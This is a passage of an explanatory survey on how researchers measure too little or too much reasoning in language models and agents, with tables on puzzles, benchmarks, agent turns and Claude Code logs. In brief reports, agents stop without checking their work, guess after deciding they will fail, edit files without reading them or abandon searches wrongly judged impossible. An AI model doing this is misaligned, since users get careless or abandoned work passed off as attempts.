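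In a later version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their main result still holds because the models failed long before they reached their output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. On River Crossing, accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

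Lawsen accepts that the collapse on Hanoi comes well below the output limit. He suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early. If so, they stop too soon because they expect a long answer, not because they can't solve the puzzle.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because the full answer is too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. They measured tokens per request because a wrong move ends the attempt, which lowers the total even if the model reasons just as much on each request. Tokens per request also rose with puzzle size and then dropped once the puzzle was too hard.

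On their solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It used the most tokens and failed most often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. Reasoning effort therefore doesn't always fall when puzzles are hard, and a puzzle's size can be a bad measure of its difficulty.

None of these experiments made a model reason for longer on a puzzle where its effort had dropped, so they don't show that it was underthinking. Some evidence suggests that more reasoning would not have helped much. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Claude's traces for eight or more disks contained almost no correct solutions, so it rarely found a correct answer and then abandoned it.

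Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that models make small errors in tracking a puzzle's state, and that these errors become more frequent as the chain of steps grows, which would explain these results. On their permutation puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 per cent at a depth of 10 moves to 34 per cent at 30. Prompting models to reason for longer added only 0.8 points, while models scored 76 to 94 per cent with tools and 17 to 42 per cent without. But prompting is a weak way to lengthen reasoning. A better test would be to take puzzles just past the peak in token use, raise the effort level until the model uses at least as many tokens as it did at the peak, and check whether it solves more puzzles.

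In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, GPT-5.2's token use grew in proportion to problem size. The model solved nearly all the problems, so the test never reached the difficulty at which Shojaee and colleagues saw reasoning effort fall.

In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on HorizonMath, their benchmark of ten solved problems for calibration and 103 that were unsolved when they chose them, in three levels of difficulty. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the solved problems and 73,900 on the hardest unsolved ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell from 79,100 to 54,800, but Kimi K2.6's rose slightly. The averages for solved problems are rough, since Claude and DeepSeek each failed only seven of them.

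In the trace of one failed attempt, DeepSeek wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and then guessed. The trace alone can't show whether a longer run would have succeeded. On the unsolved problems, giving up may have avoided wasted computation.

### Approaches dropped too early

A model can also use plenty of tokens but spread them over too many approaches. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, looked for this in wrong answers from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They call each approach within a trace a thought, and their method has four steps:

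1. Llama-3.3-70B finds phrases such as "alternatively", decides whether each one marks a real change of approach, and splits the trace at those that do.
2. Two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs each receive the problem, the right answer and one thought, and try to carry the thought through to that answer.
3. Each of these judges rates its confidence that the thought leads to the right answer. The thought counts as correct if either gives the top rating, 2.
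4. The evaluator calculates how much of each response came after the first correct thought.

The result is the underthinking score:

underthinking score = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / total tokens)

*N* is the number of wrong responses. A response with no correct thought scores zero, on the grounds that the model did not understand the problem.

In their main example, QwQ works on a problem whose equations resemble those of two ellipses. In its first thought, it notes the resemblance and sets the two expressions equal, which is a valid approach. That thought ends at token 411, but the model produces 24 more and ends with a guess at token 7,681. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95 per cent.

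This response is long but underthought, because its 25 thoughts average only about 307 tokens each and no approach gets much attention. A token count alone would misclassify it as overthinking. Cutting the response off at token 411 would not have helped, because the model had not yet worked out the answer. The model needed to use more tokens on the first approach and fewer on the other 24.

Wang and colleagues found that wrong responses had, on average, 225 per cent more tokens than right ones and 418 per cent more thought switches. Their greater length explains only part of the increase in switches, because the two figures imply that wrong responses had roughly 37 per cent fewer tokens per switch.

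The underthinking score can give a misleading ranking of models because it covers only wrong answers. Multiplying it by the share of wrong answers gives a score over all responses, with right answers counted as zero:

| Benchmark and model | Wrong answers | Score on wrong answers | Score over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 level 5, QwQ | 15.7% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| MATH500 level 5, DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5% | 65.4% | 4.9% |
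| GPQA, QwQ | 40.4% | 48.3% | 19.5% |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 26.8% | 58.8% | 15.8% |
| AIME24, QwQ | 53.3% | 65.0% | 34.6% |
| AIME24, DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 37.0% | 9.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks worse than QwQ on two of the three benchmarks when the score counts only wrong answers, but better on all three when it counts all answers. Its wrong-answer score on AIME24 is based on only eight answers.

The score also misses cases where a model finds the right approach but immediately stops and guesses. Almost no tokens follow the correct thought, so the score is close to zero.

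Wang and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. That figure is probably too high. In a check on 90 thoughts, their judge models correctly classified 82.9 per cent of the correct thoughts and 81.8 per cent of the incorrect ones, so an incorrect thought has about an 18 per cent chance of being judged correct. If these errors are independent, a response with six thoughts, all incorrect, has a 70 per cent chance of having at least one judged correct, and a response with 25 is almost certain to. The judges also see the right answer, and they may be able to finish an approach that the original model could not.

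Having the original model continue from the end of the thought avoids both problems. If it succeeds more often from there than when it starts over, it dropped a promising approach.

Wang and colleagues also tried to discourage switching directly. Their method, TIP, makes words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. It subtracts 3 from the model's raw score for each of these words, which cuts the odds of choosing one about twentyfold. They chose these settings on older AIME problems and then ran each test problem 32 times:

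| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, MATH500 level 5 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME24 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME24 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME24 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, which is some evidence that the models had been switching too readily. But the largest gain came with the smallest cut in switching, so the number of switches can't fully explain the gains. When the group instead prompted DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea, its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4 per cent.

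TIP also lowered QwQ's underthinking score over all AIME24 responses from 40.6 to 35.8 per cent, mostly because QwQ gave fewer wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, the score fell only from about 66 to 64 per cent.

Newer models still switch strategies often. Wang, Motwani and colleagues measured this on HorizonMath by counting keywords. GLM 5.1 switched 1.04 times per 1,000 tokens on the solved problems and 3.00 times on the hardest unsolved ones. The rate rose from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi K2.6 and from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi, the weakest of the three, switched most at every difficulty level. The researchers did not judge whether the dropped strategies were good, and trying many strategies may be sensible on a problem nobody has solved.

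### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Wrong answers are longer than right ones in many other studies too. On HorizonMath, all seven models compared used more tokens on wrong answers, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 39,900 tokens on wrong answers and 18,400 on right ones. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the median failed attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one.

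It is tempting to conclude that long reasoning causes errors. But harder items lead both to longer reasoning and to more errors, so the two would go together even if length had no effect. Take 100 easy and 100 hard items, with invented figures:

| | Tokens per answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard items | 6,000 | 30 | 70 |
| **Average tokens over both** | | **2,250** | **5,375** |

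Wrong answers are 2.4 times as long as right answers overall, but the two have the same length within each group. A developer who capped reasoning at 3,000 tokens because of the overall difference might lose many of the 30 right answers on hard items.

One remedy is to compare several answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) compared answers both within and across questions, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. It sampled ten answers per question on GSM8K and MATH. Across questions, DeepScaleR's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,106 tokens and its right ones 2,460.

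They then ranked the ten answers to each question by length. The best rank varied:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Fourth shortest | Second shortest |
| DeepScaleR | Second shortest | Shortest |

In three of the four cases, accuracy rose and then fell as answers got longer, so the shortest answers were slightly too short. The decline among the longest answers partly reflects the limit of about 8,000 tokens, since a truncated answer is usually wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) excluded truncated answers and still found that the shortest answer to a question was up to 34.5 points more accurate than the longest.

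Even this comparison doesn't prove that length causes errors, because a model may write more after an attempt has gone wrong. A stronger test is to vary the budget or effort level on the same items, as in the inverse-scaling experiments.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tests spatial reasoning with interactive CAPTCHAs. Across ten models at medium effort, those that used more thinking tokens tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.75). But when the researchers ran four models on all 125 tasks at every effort level, raising the effort helped some of them, so the comparison between models is little evidence of what more reasoning would do for any one model. Stronger models also used relatively more of their thinking on the harder tasks, while weaker models thought almost as long on the easy ones.

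Su and colleagues also looked for underthinking on hard questions. If a model recognised difficulty, it should write most on the questions that neither model ever solved. Instead, both models wrote more on MATH questions that DeepScaleR sometimes solved and R1-Distill never did:

| Average tokens | Neither model solved | Only DeepScaleR sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 5,846 | 6,646 |
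| R1-Distill | 6,500 | 7,387 |

Su and colleagues interpret this as underthinking. The finding resembles the drop in effort on Apple's puzzles and has the same weakness, because nobody checked whether longer answers would have solved the hardest questions. Low accuracy on UnderthinkingBench, the hard half of Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark, can mean either too little reasoning or too little ability.

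### Whether visible hesitation predicts success

Some evaluators look at what a trace contains, on the assumption that a model that checks and doubts its work is reasoning well. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this on 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked whether each trace showed any of nine behaviours. For each behaviour, they calculated its Behavioral Lift:

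lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of responses, depending on the benchmark, while similar models without thinking did so in 3 to 15 per cent. The thinking models also tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty far more often. Other behaviours were more closely linked to right answers than these three.

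Lift has the same problem as length, because a hard question can produce both hesitation and a wrong answer. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore took eight traces for each of 250 MATH500 problems from Qwen3-4B, and compared traces of the same problem:

| Behaviour | Lift over all text traces | Same-problem difference, thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +12.4 points | +26.7 points |
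| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Expressions of uncertainty appear to predict failure across all traces, but not when traces for the same problem are compared. The two columns cover different models and questions, so difficulty may not explain the whole change. Still, an evaluator who treated every "maybe" as a sign of failure would mostly be identifying hard questions.

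Self-correction is a better sign that a model will reach the right answer, especially after a reasoning error. Among traces with at least one such error, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer. On MATH500, thinking models recovered from reasoning errors 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for models without thinking. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, thinking models recovered less often than the others, at 11.1 per cent compared with 24.5 per cent.

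Well-matched confidence is one of the behaviours most strongly linked to right answers. However, GPT-4o was given the right answer when it judged whether a model's confidence was justified, and confidence looks misplaced when the answer is known to be wrong. GPT-4o seldom labelled confidence as well matched when a right answer came from bad reasoning, so it was not simply copying the answer key. But the measured link doesn't show how well the label would predict success for someone who doesn't have the answer.

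The usefulness of these signs also depends on the model. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the lift from self-correction was 30.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.9 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model corrected itself in 61.3 per cent of its responses, so its self-correction is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right.

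## Measuring reasoning turn by turn in agents

An agent chooses at every turn whether to reason. The reasoning it writes before one action stays in its context and can guide actions several turns later, so a turn without reasoning isn't necessarily underthought.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, describe an agent that has to make violet paint in a simulated art studio. Before its first action, it reasons at length that it should combine red and blue in a glass cup. It tries to pick up the red paint, and the simulator replies that liquids have to be poured. The agent reasons again and pours the red paint into the cup. On the last three of its five turns, it adds the blue, mixes the two and selects the result without further reasoning, but the plan for those turns is already in its context.

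Paired runs are also harder with agents. There are more than a million ways to choose which turns of a 20-turn task get reasoning. Once two runs take different actions, they receive different results, so turn 8 of one is no longer comparable with turn 8 of the other. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying a recorded trajectory and deleting some of its reasoning.

### How far earlier reasoning reaches

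They began with successful trajectories in which Qwen3.5-9B had reasoned at every turn. The tasks came from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff turn.
2. Keep the reasoning up to and including that turn, delete all later reasoning, and leave every action and result in place.
3. At each later turn, have the model generate its next action four times from the shortened context.
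4. Calculate the recovery rate, which is the share of these attempts that match the original action.

Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported actions over several turns. Reasoning can support later actions only if it stays in the context, which did not always happen in Claude Code, as the next section describes.

Recovery rates are expensive because the model has to write new actions for every turn tested. A cheaper method is to measure how probable the model finds the original action once the reasoning is gone. For an action of *M* tokens,

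score = (1/*M*) × Σ log(probability of each token)

drop = score with all the reasoning − score with some reasoning deleted

A drop of 0.69 means the typical token has become half as probable, and a drop of 0.001 means it has become 0.1 per cent less probable. Cheng and colleagues found that recovery rates were generally lower when drops were larger.

Calculating these scores doesn't require the model to generate anything. The trajectories had up to 30 turns, and the model only has to read one of that length about 30 times. Testing every turn after the first against its own action and all later ones would take 435 checks, or 1,740 generated actions at four per check.

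### Removing reasoning one turn at a time

Cheng and colleagues use these drops to find out which turns needed their reasoning:

1. Score every action with all the reasoning in place.
2. Delete the reasoning at the second turn, then score that turn's action and every later action again.
3. If no score has dropped by more than 0.001, leave the reasoning out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat this for each later turn, without restoring the reasoning already left out.

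Here is an invented trajectory in which an agent fixes the login bug from earlier in four turns:

| Turn | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A failure after an hour suggests an expired credential. Find the code that retries logins, fix it and test it. | Search for the retry code |
| 2 | Open this file. A normal test is too short to show the bug, so set the clock forward an hour at the end. | Open the file |
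| 3 | The code never refreshes the credential. Add a refresh. | Edit the file |
| 4 | Set the clock forward an hour for the test. | Run the test with the clock set forward |

The test might give these drops:

| Reasoning deleted | Drop for action 2 | Drop for action 3 | Drop for action 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | Leave out |
| Turn 3 | – | 0.4100 | 0.0004 | Put back |
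| Turn 4 | – | – | 0.6900 | Put back |

Reasoning remains at three of the four turns (1, 3 and 4), so the skip ratio is 25 per cent. The agent did not need to reason at turn 2, because the plan from turn 1 already led it to open the file and its reasoning at turn 4 repeats the point about the clock.

If turn 4 had not repeated that point, deleting the reasoning at turn 2 would still have had almost no effect on action 2 but would have made action 4 much less likely. A test that compared only the action at the same turn would have missed the effect on action 4.

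### What trained agents skipped

Cheng and colleagues then used the test to train Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned it on successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, leaving out the reasoning the test had marked as removable. During reinforcement learning, they applied the test to the model's own successful attempts and taught it to end its reasoning immediately on turns that didn't need any.

They also used two more benchmarks, AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, and DeepSearch, which consists of questions that may require searching. The table compares the result with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

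| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training | Success, removal-based training | Reasoning tokens per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 → 1,403 |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 → 535 |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 → 1,900 |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 → 822 |

The new training cut reasoning tokens by 32 to 80 per cent. Success changed by at most 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance on test sets of 400 to 1,819 tasks.

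These totals do not show where the savings came from. For an agent, the earlier formula for average thinking tokens gains a third factor:

reasoning tokens per trajectory = turns × trigger rate × tokens per turn with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues report everything except the number of turns, which the other figures imply. This table compares the model before and after the reinforcement learning stage:

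| Benchmark | Skip ratio | Tokens per turn with reasoning | Implied turns | Reasoning tokens per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 37% → 70% | 132 → 273 | 24 → 17 | 1,966 → 1,403 |
| WebShop | 7% → 56% | 144 → 101 | 9 → 12 | 1,232 → 535 |
| AppWorld | 8% → 52% | 273 → 302 | 13 → 13 | 3,330 → 1,900 |
| DeepSearch | 2% → 6% | 259 → 117 | 7 → 7 | 1,856 → 822 |

On DeepSearch, nearly all the saving came from shorter reasoning, since the agent still reasoned on 94 per cent of its turns. On ScienceWorld, the agent reasoned on far fewer turns but for twice as long, and its trajectories became shorter. Success there rose from 43 to 73 per cent during this stage, so the trajectories may be shorter simply because fewer attempts failed and ran to the 30-turn limit. A change in the skip ratio can therefore come partly from a change in which turns the agent reaches.

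### Limits of the removal test

The test starts from successful trajectories, so it can detect overthinking, or reasoning that the run did not need, but it cannot show whether a failed run needed more reasoning. A high skip ratio is therefore not evidence that the agent reasons often enough.

The test also uses the original action as the standard, even though another action may have worked just as well. If the agent would have opened the same file with a different command without the reasoning, the test may count the reasoning as needed. It can also count reasoning as needed when that reasoning led the agent into a detour, because deleting it makes the detour less likely.

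The test always leaves the first turn's reasoning in place, so it cannot show whether a task needed any reasoning. On a seven-turn task, the measured skip ratio cannot exceed 86 per cent.

The result also depends on the order of removal. If the evaluator tested the login trajectory from the last turn backwards, they could remove the reasoning at turn 4, because turn 2 already contains the point about the clock. The reasoning at turn 2 would then have to stay, because the action at turn 4 would depend on it. Both orders leave reasoning on three turns, but not the same three. An evaluator could run the test in both directions and count reasoning as needed only if it survives both. Turn 1 is never tested, so only the reasoning at turn 3 meets that standard here.

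Replaying a trajectory also holds the later reasoning fixed. The agent read its turn 2 reasoning before writing its turn 4 reasoning, and might never have thought of the clock if it hadn't.

Reasoning that the test does not identify as removable may still be unnecessary. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues no longer excluded removable reasoning from the reinforcement learning reward, but still trained the agent to skip it. On ScienceWorld, this agent used 609 reasoning tokens per trajectory, compared with 1,403 for the main version, and succeeded almost as often (73.0 per cent, compared with 73.3). On WebShop, it used 124 tokens instead of 535, but success fell from 53.4 to 46.0 per cent. The main version therefore probably still overthought on ScienceWorld, but less so on WebShop.

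A more direct test restarts the agent from a given turn, with and without reasoning at that turn, and lets it finish the task. This compares success rates instead of resemblance to the original action, and it also works on failed trajectories. But by the earlier estimate, detecting a 40-point gain takes about 34 runs in each mode, or 68 for a single turn, so the test is practical only for a sample of turns.

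Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, looked for turns at which a failing agent should have reasoned. They tracked the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the conversation so far. The changes in these states from one turn to the next tended to reverse direction more in failed runs than in successful ones. Turning on reasoning when the states suggested a run was going wrong raised success on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 24.1 to 39.6 per cent and cut token use by 11.2 per cent.

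This is evidence that well-timed reasoning can help an agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail. To separate the effect of timing from that of the amount of reasoning, an evaluator would compare this agent with one that reasons on the same number of turns, chosen at random. The evaluator would also need access to the hidden states, which companies don't normally provide for closed models.

### How often an agent should plan

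*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) studies a simpler form of the placement problem, in which an agent either writes a new plan before acting or continues with its old one. Its rule for when to write a new plan is much like the earlier cost test for paired runs, but it also counts instability, the harm done when an agent keeps changing plans.

An agent's plan becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change, an effect called plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones.

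They had Llama-3.3-70B play 100 games of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with different instructions about how often to plan:

| Planning frequency | Score (0 to 1) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps used about 20 times as many tokens as never planning and gave a modest improvement. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of that improvement. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, which supports the idea that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

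The best planning frequency depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the route task when it never planned or planned about once at the start. It did much worse on Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tags for plans with the tags it had learned to use for thinking. An evaluator who didn't read the outputs could mistake this formatting problem for overthinking.

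A fixed schedule sets the frequency of planning but takes no account of when a plan is needed. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or not at all. They therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide for itself, first on example games with plans at varying intervals and then with reinforcement learning:

| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
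|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Planning helped only the model trained on examples of it. That smaller model scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model did on its best planning schedule, and used 85 per cent fewer tokens. But the two models differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't show that the smaller model chose better moments to plan. Running the smaller model on a fixed schedule with the same number of plans would test that.

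A judge model provided some evidence about the timing. It classified 20 per cent of the trained agent's plans as completed within 15 steps, 41 per cent as replaced for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, and the remaining 39 per cent as neither.

### Which steps an agent learns to skip

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptR1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to decide at each step of a search task whether to reason. The reward included a bonus for skipping reasoning, but only if the answer was good enough, with an F1 score of at least 0.6. (F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference.) The table compares the skip ratio before and after training, and the F1 score with that of Graph-R1, a similarly trained model without the bonus:

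| Dataset | Skip ratio | F1, Graph-R1 | F1, AdaptR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11% → 100% | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 13% → 62% | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| MuSiQue | 13% → 51% | 48.3 | 53.4 |
| Natural Questions | 23% → 100% | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| PopQA | 31% → 100% | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| TriviaQA | 20% → 99.6% | 72.0 | 72.8 |

On four of the six datasets, the trained model almost never reasoned, and its answers were about as good as Graph-R1's. Each test set has only 128 questions, so the small gains in F1 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that skipping reasoning did much harm.

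AdaptR1 also complicates the earlier recording rule. The model skips reasoning by writing "no_think" inside its thinking block, which seems to account for the ten thinking tokens per step on HotpotQA. A script that counted any text in the block as reasoning would report a trigger rate of 100 per cent there, when the true rate is zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that overthinking happens mainly in the early steps, while the model plans its search, and not at the end, when it combines what it has found. Their results on MuSiQue are much less clear. A weight in the reward sets how much a skip at the first step counts compared with later skips, and changing it altered the pattern completely:

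| Weight on the first step | Skipped at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 7% | 98% | 90% | 48.1 |
| 0.5 (equal) | 100% | 97% | 4% | 4% | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52.4 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 47.4 |
| 0.9 (used in the main results) | 100% | 0% | 84% | 20% | 53.4 |

Only the model with equal weights clearly fits the paper's conclusion. The model in the main results usually skipped the third step, and the one that never skipped scored only a point lower. The steps a model learned to skip therefore seem to depend heavily on the reward, and perhaps on chance in training, so they are weak evidence of which steps needed reasoning.

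Longer training also led to underthinking. On MuSiQue, F1 peaked above 60 as thinking fell towards 80 tokens, then dropped to about 45 as thinking fell to about 60 tokens.

### When reasoning replaces action

An agent can often find something out by acting, for example by running a test, or try to work out the result in advance. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment, which is narrower than the definition used so far. They look for three patterns:

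- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning but makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** after a setback, the agent issues several actions at once without waiting for the result of each.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops without checking its work, because it is convinced that it has succeeded or that it cannot succeed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3,908 agent trajectories (4,018 according to the abstract) from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It scored each one from 0 (always interacts with the environment) to 10 (relies entirely on its own reasoning), without information about whether the agent had succeeded.

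Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Cuadron and colleagues describe the reasoning models' score as nearly three times as high, but it is about 1.6 times as high. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models.

These correlations are across different models, so they do not show that overthinking caused the failures. In the two model families tested at several sizes, smaller models had higher overthinking scores. Smaller models also tend to fix fewer bugs, so a lack of ability could explain both the overthinking and the failures.

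The overthinking score is also a poor measure of how much an agent reasons. OpenAI's o1 averaged 2.8 at low effort and 2.4 at high effort, so it seemed to overthink slightly less when it reasoned more. The judge could not read the model's hidden reasoning and had to infer overthinking from o1's actions.

Some of the score may reflect how the agent calls its tools. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 use its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing them as text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1 to 47.7 per cent. The judge's instructions also penalise several actions in one turn, although agents in AppWorld are told to group their calls to save steps. An agent that repeats the same failed fix scores 0, because the instructions include the line "Stuck in a loop is good". Cuadron and colleagues report a strong correlation between the judge and human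 experts, but based on only 20 trajectories.

Their best evidence comes from comparing attempts at the same bug, which keeps difficulty constant:

| Use of o1 | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Lower-scoring of two attempts, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Lowest-scoring of three attempts, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

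If the score were unrelated to success, picking the lower-scoring attempt would still have fixed about 21 per cent of the bugs. The score can therefore help a developer choose between attempts, although these costs appear to exclude running the judge. But the score may not identify why an attempt failed, because an agent that gives up early gets a high score and usually fails, whether it gave up because of its reasoning or because the bug was too hard.

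### Thinking that displaces a needed tool

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned thinking on and off in different parts of the same system. A Qwen3-8B orchestrator planned the work and delegated it to three sub-agents that could search the web, run code and read files. They tested the system on AIME, GPQA, MuSiQue and GAIA, whose tasks often require tools.

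| Where thinking was on | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| Everywhere | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% |

Thinking in the orchestrator produced most of the benefit and added only 0.6 seconds per question, because it reduced the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Thinking in the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds per question.

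Fewer tool calls are not a problem in themselves. On GPQA, the total fell from 72 to 5 while accuracy rose by 16 points, so most of those calls were probably unnecessary. But Żywot and colleagues also describe three cases in which thinking turned a right answer into a wrong one:

- The orchestrator tried to solve a computational problem in its head and gave a wrong answer. Without thinking, it had used the code tool and got the answer right.
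- It became convinced of something while thinking and searched for confirmation, although a neutral query had found the right answer.
- It decided that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it.

The first and third cases are what Cuadron and colleagues call premature disengagement, but the comparison with thinking turned off makes it much clearer that thinking contributed to the failure. These examples were selected, so they do not show how common the problem is.

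To estimate that, an evaluator can run every task in both modes and select those where the agent used a tool only in direct mode. Suppose there are 50 such tasks. Both modes succeed on 30 of them, so thinking avoided an unnecessary tool call. Only thinking mode succeeds on another 12, so the agent did better without the tool. Only direct mode succeeds on the other 8, so thinking may have led the agent to skip a tool it needed. The evaluator should repeat those 8 tasks several times in each mode to rule out chance.

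## Watching reasoning in a deployed product: Claude Code in early 2026

A team that uses an agent at work can't hold its tasks constant, and the company that runs the agent can change it at any time, but the team can keep logs. In early 2026, when many people were complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful, some users studied their logs.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed one of the most detailed complaints on GitHub on 2 April, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the analysis behind the complaint, covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. It concludes that Claude had begun to think much less and that its work had suffered as a result. Anthropic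 published its own explanation three weeks later, so we can check how much the users had learned from their logs.

### What the users measured

The team couldn't simply read the reasoning, because Claude Code stopped showing it partway through the period. Nearly every thinking block contained text on 5 March, and none did from 12 March. The blocks still carried signatures, the encrypted copies of the full reasoning mentioned earlier. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so the team used signatures to estimate how long the hidden reasoning was:

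| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

The team also counted several kinds of behaviour:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
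| Visible reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the early logs, Claude typically opened the file it was about to change, looked at related files and tests, and searched for other uses of the code. Later it often edited straight away. Some of these edits put new code between a function and the comment that described it. The reversals are phrases such as "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" in Claude's visible output, similar to the reflection words researchers use to detect leakage.

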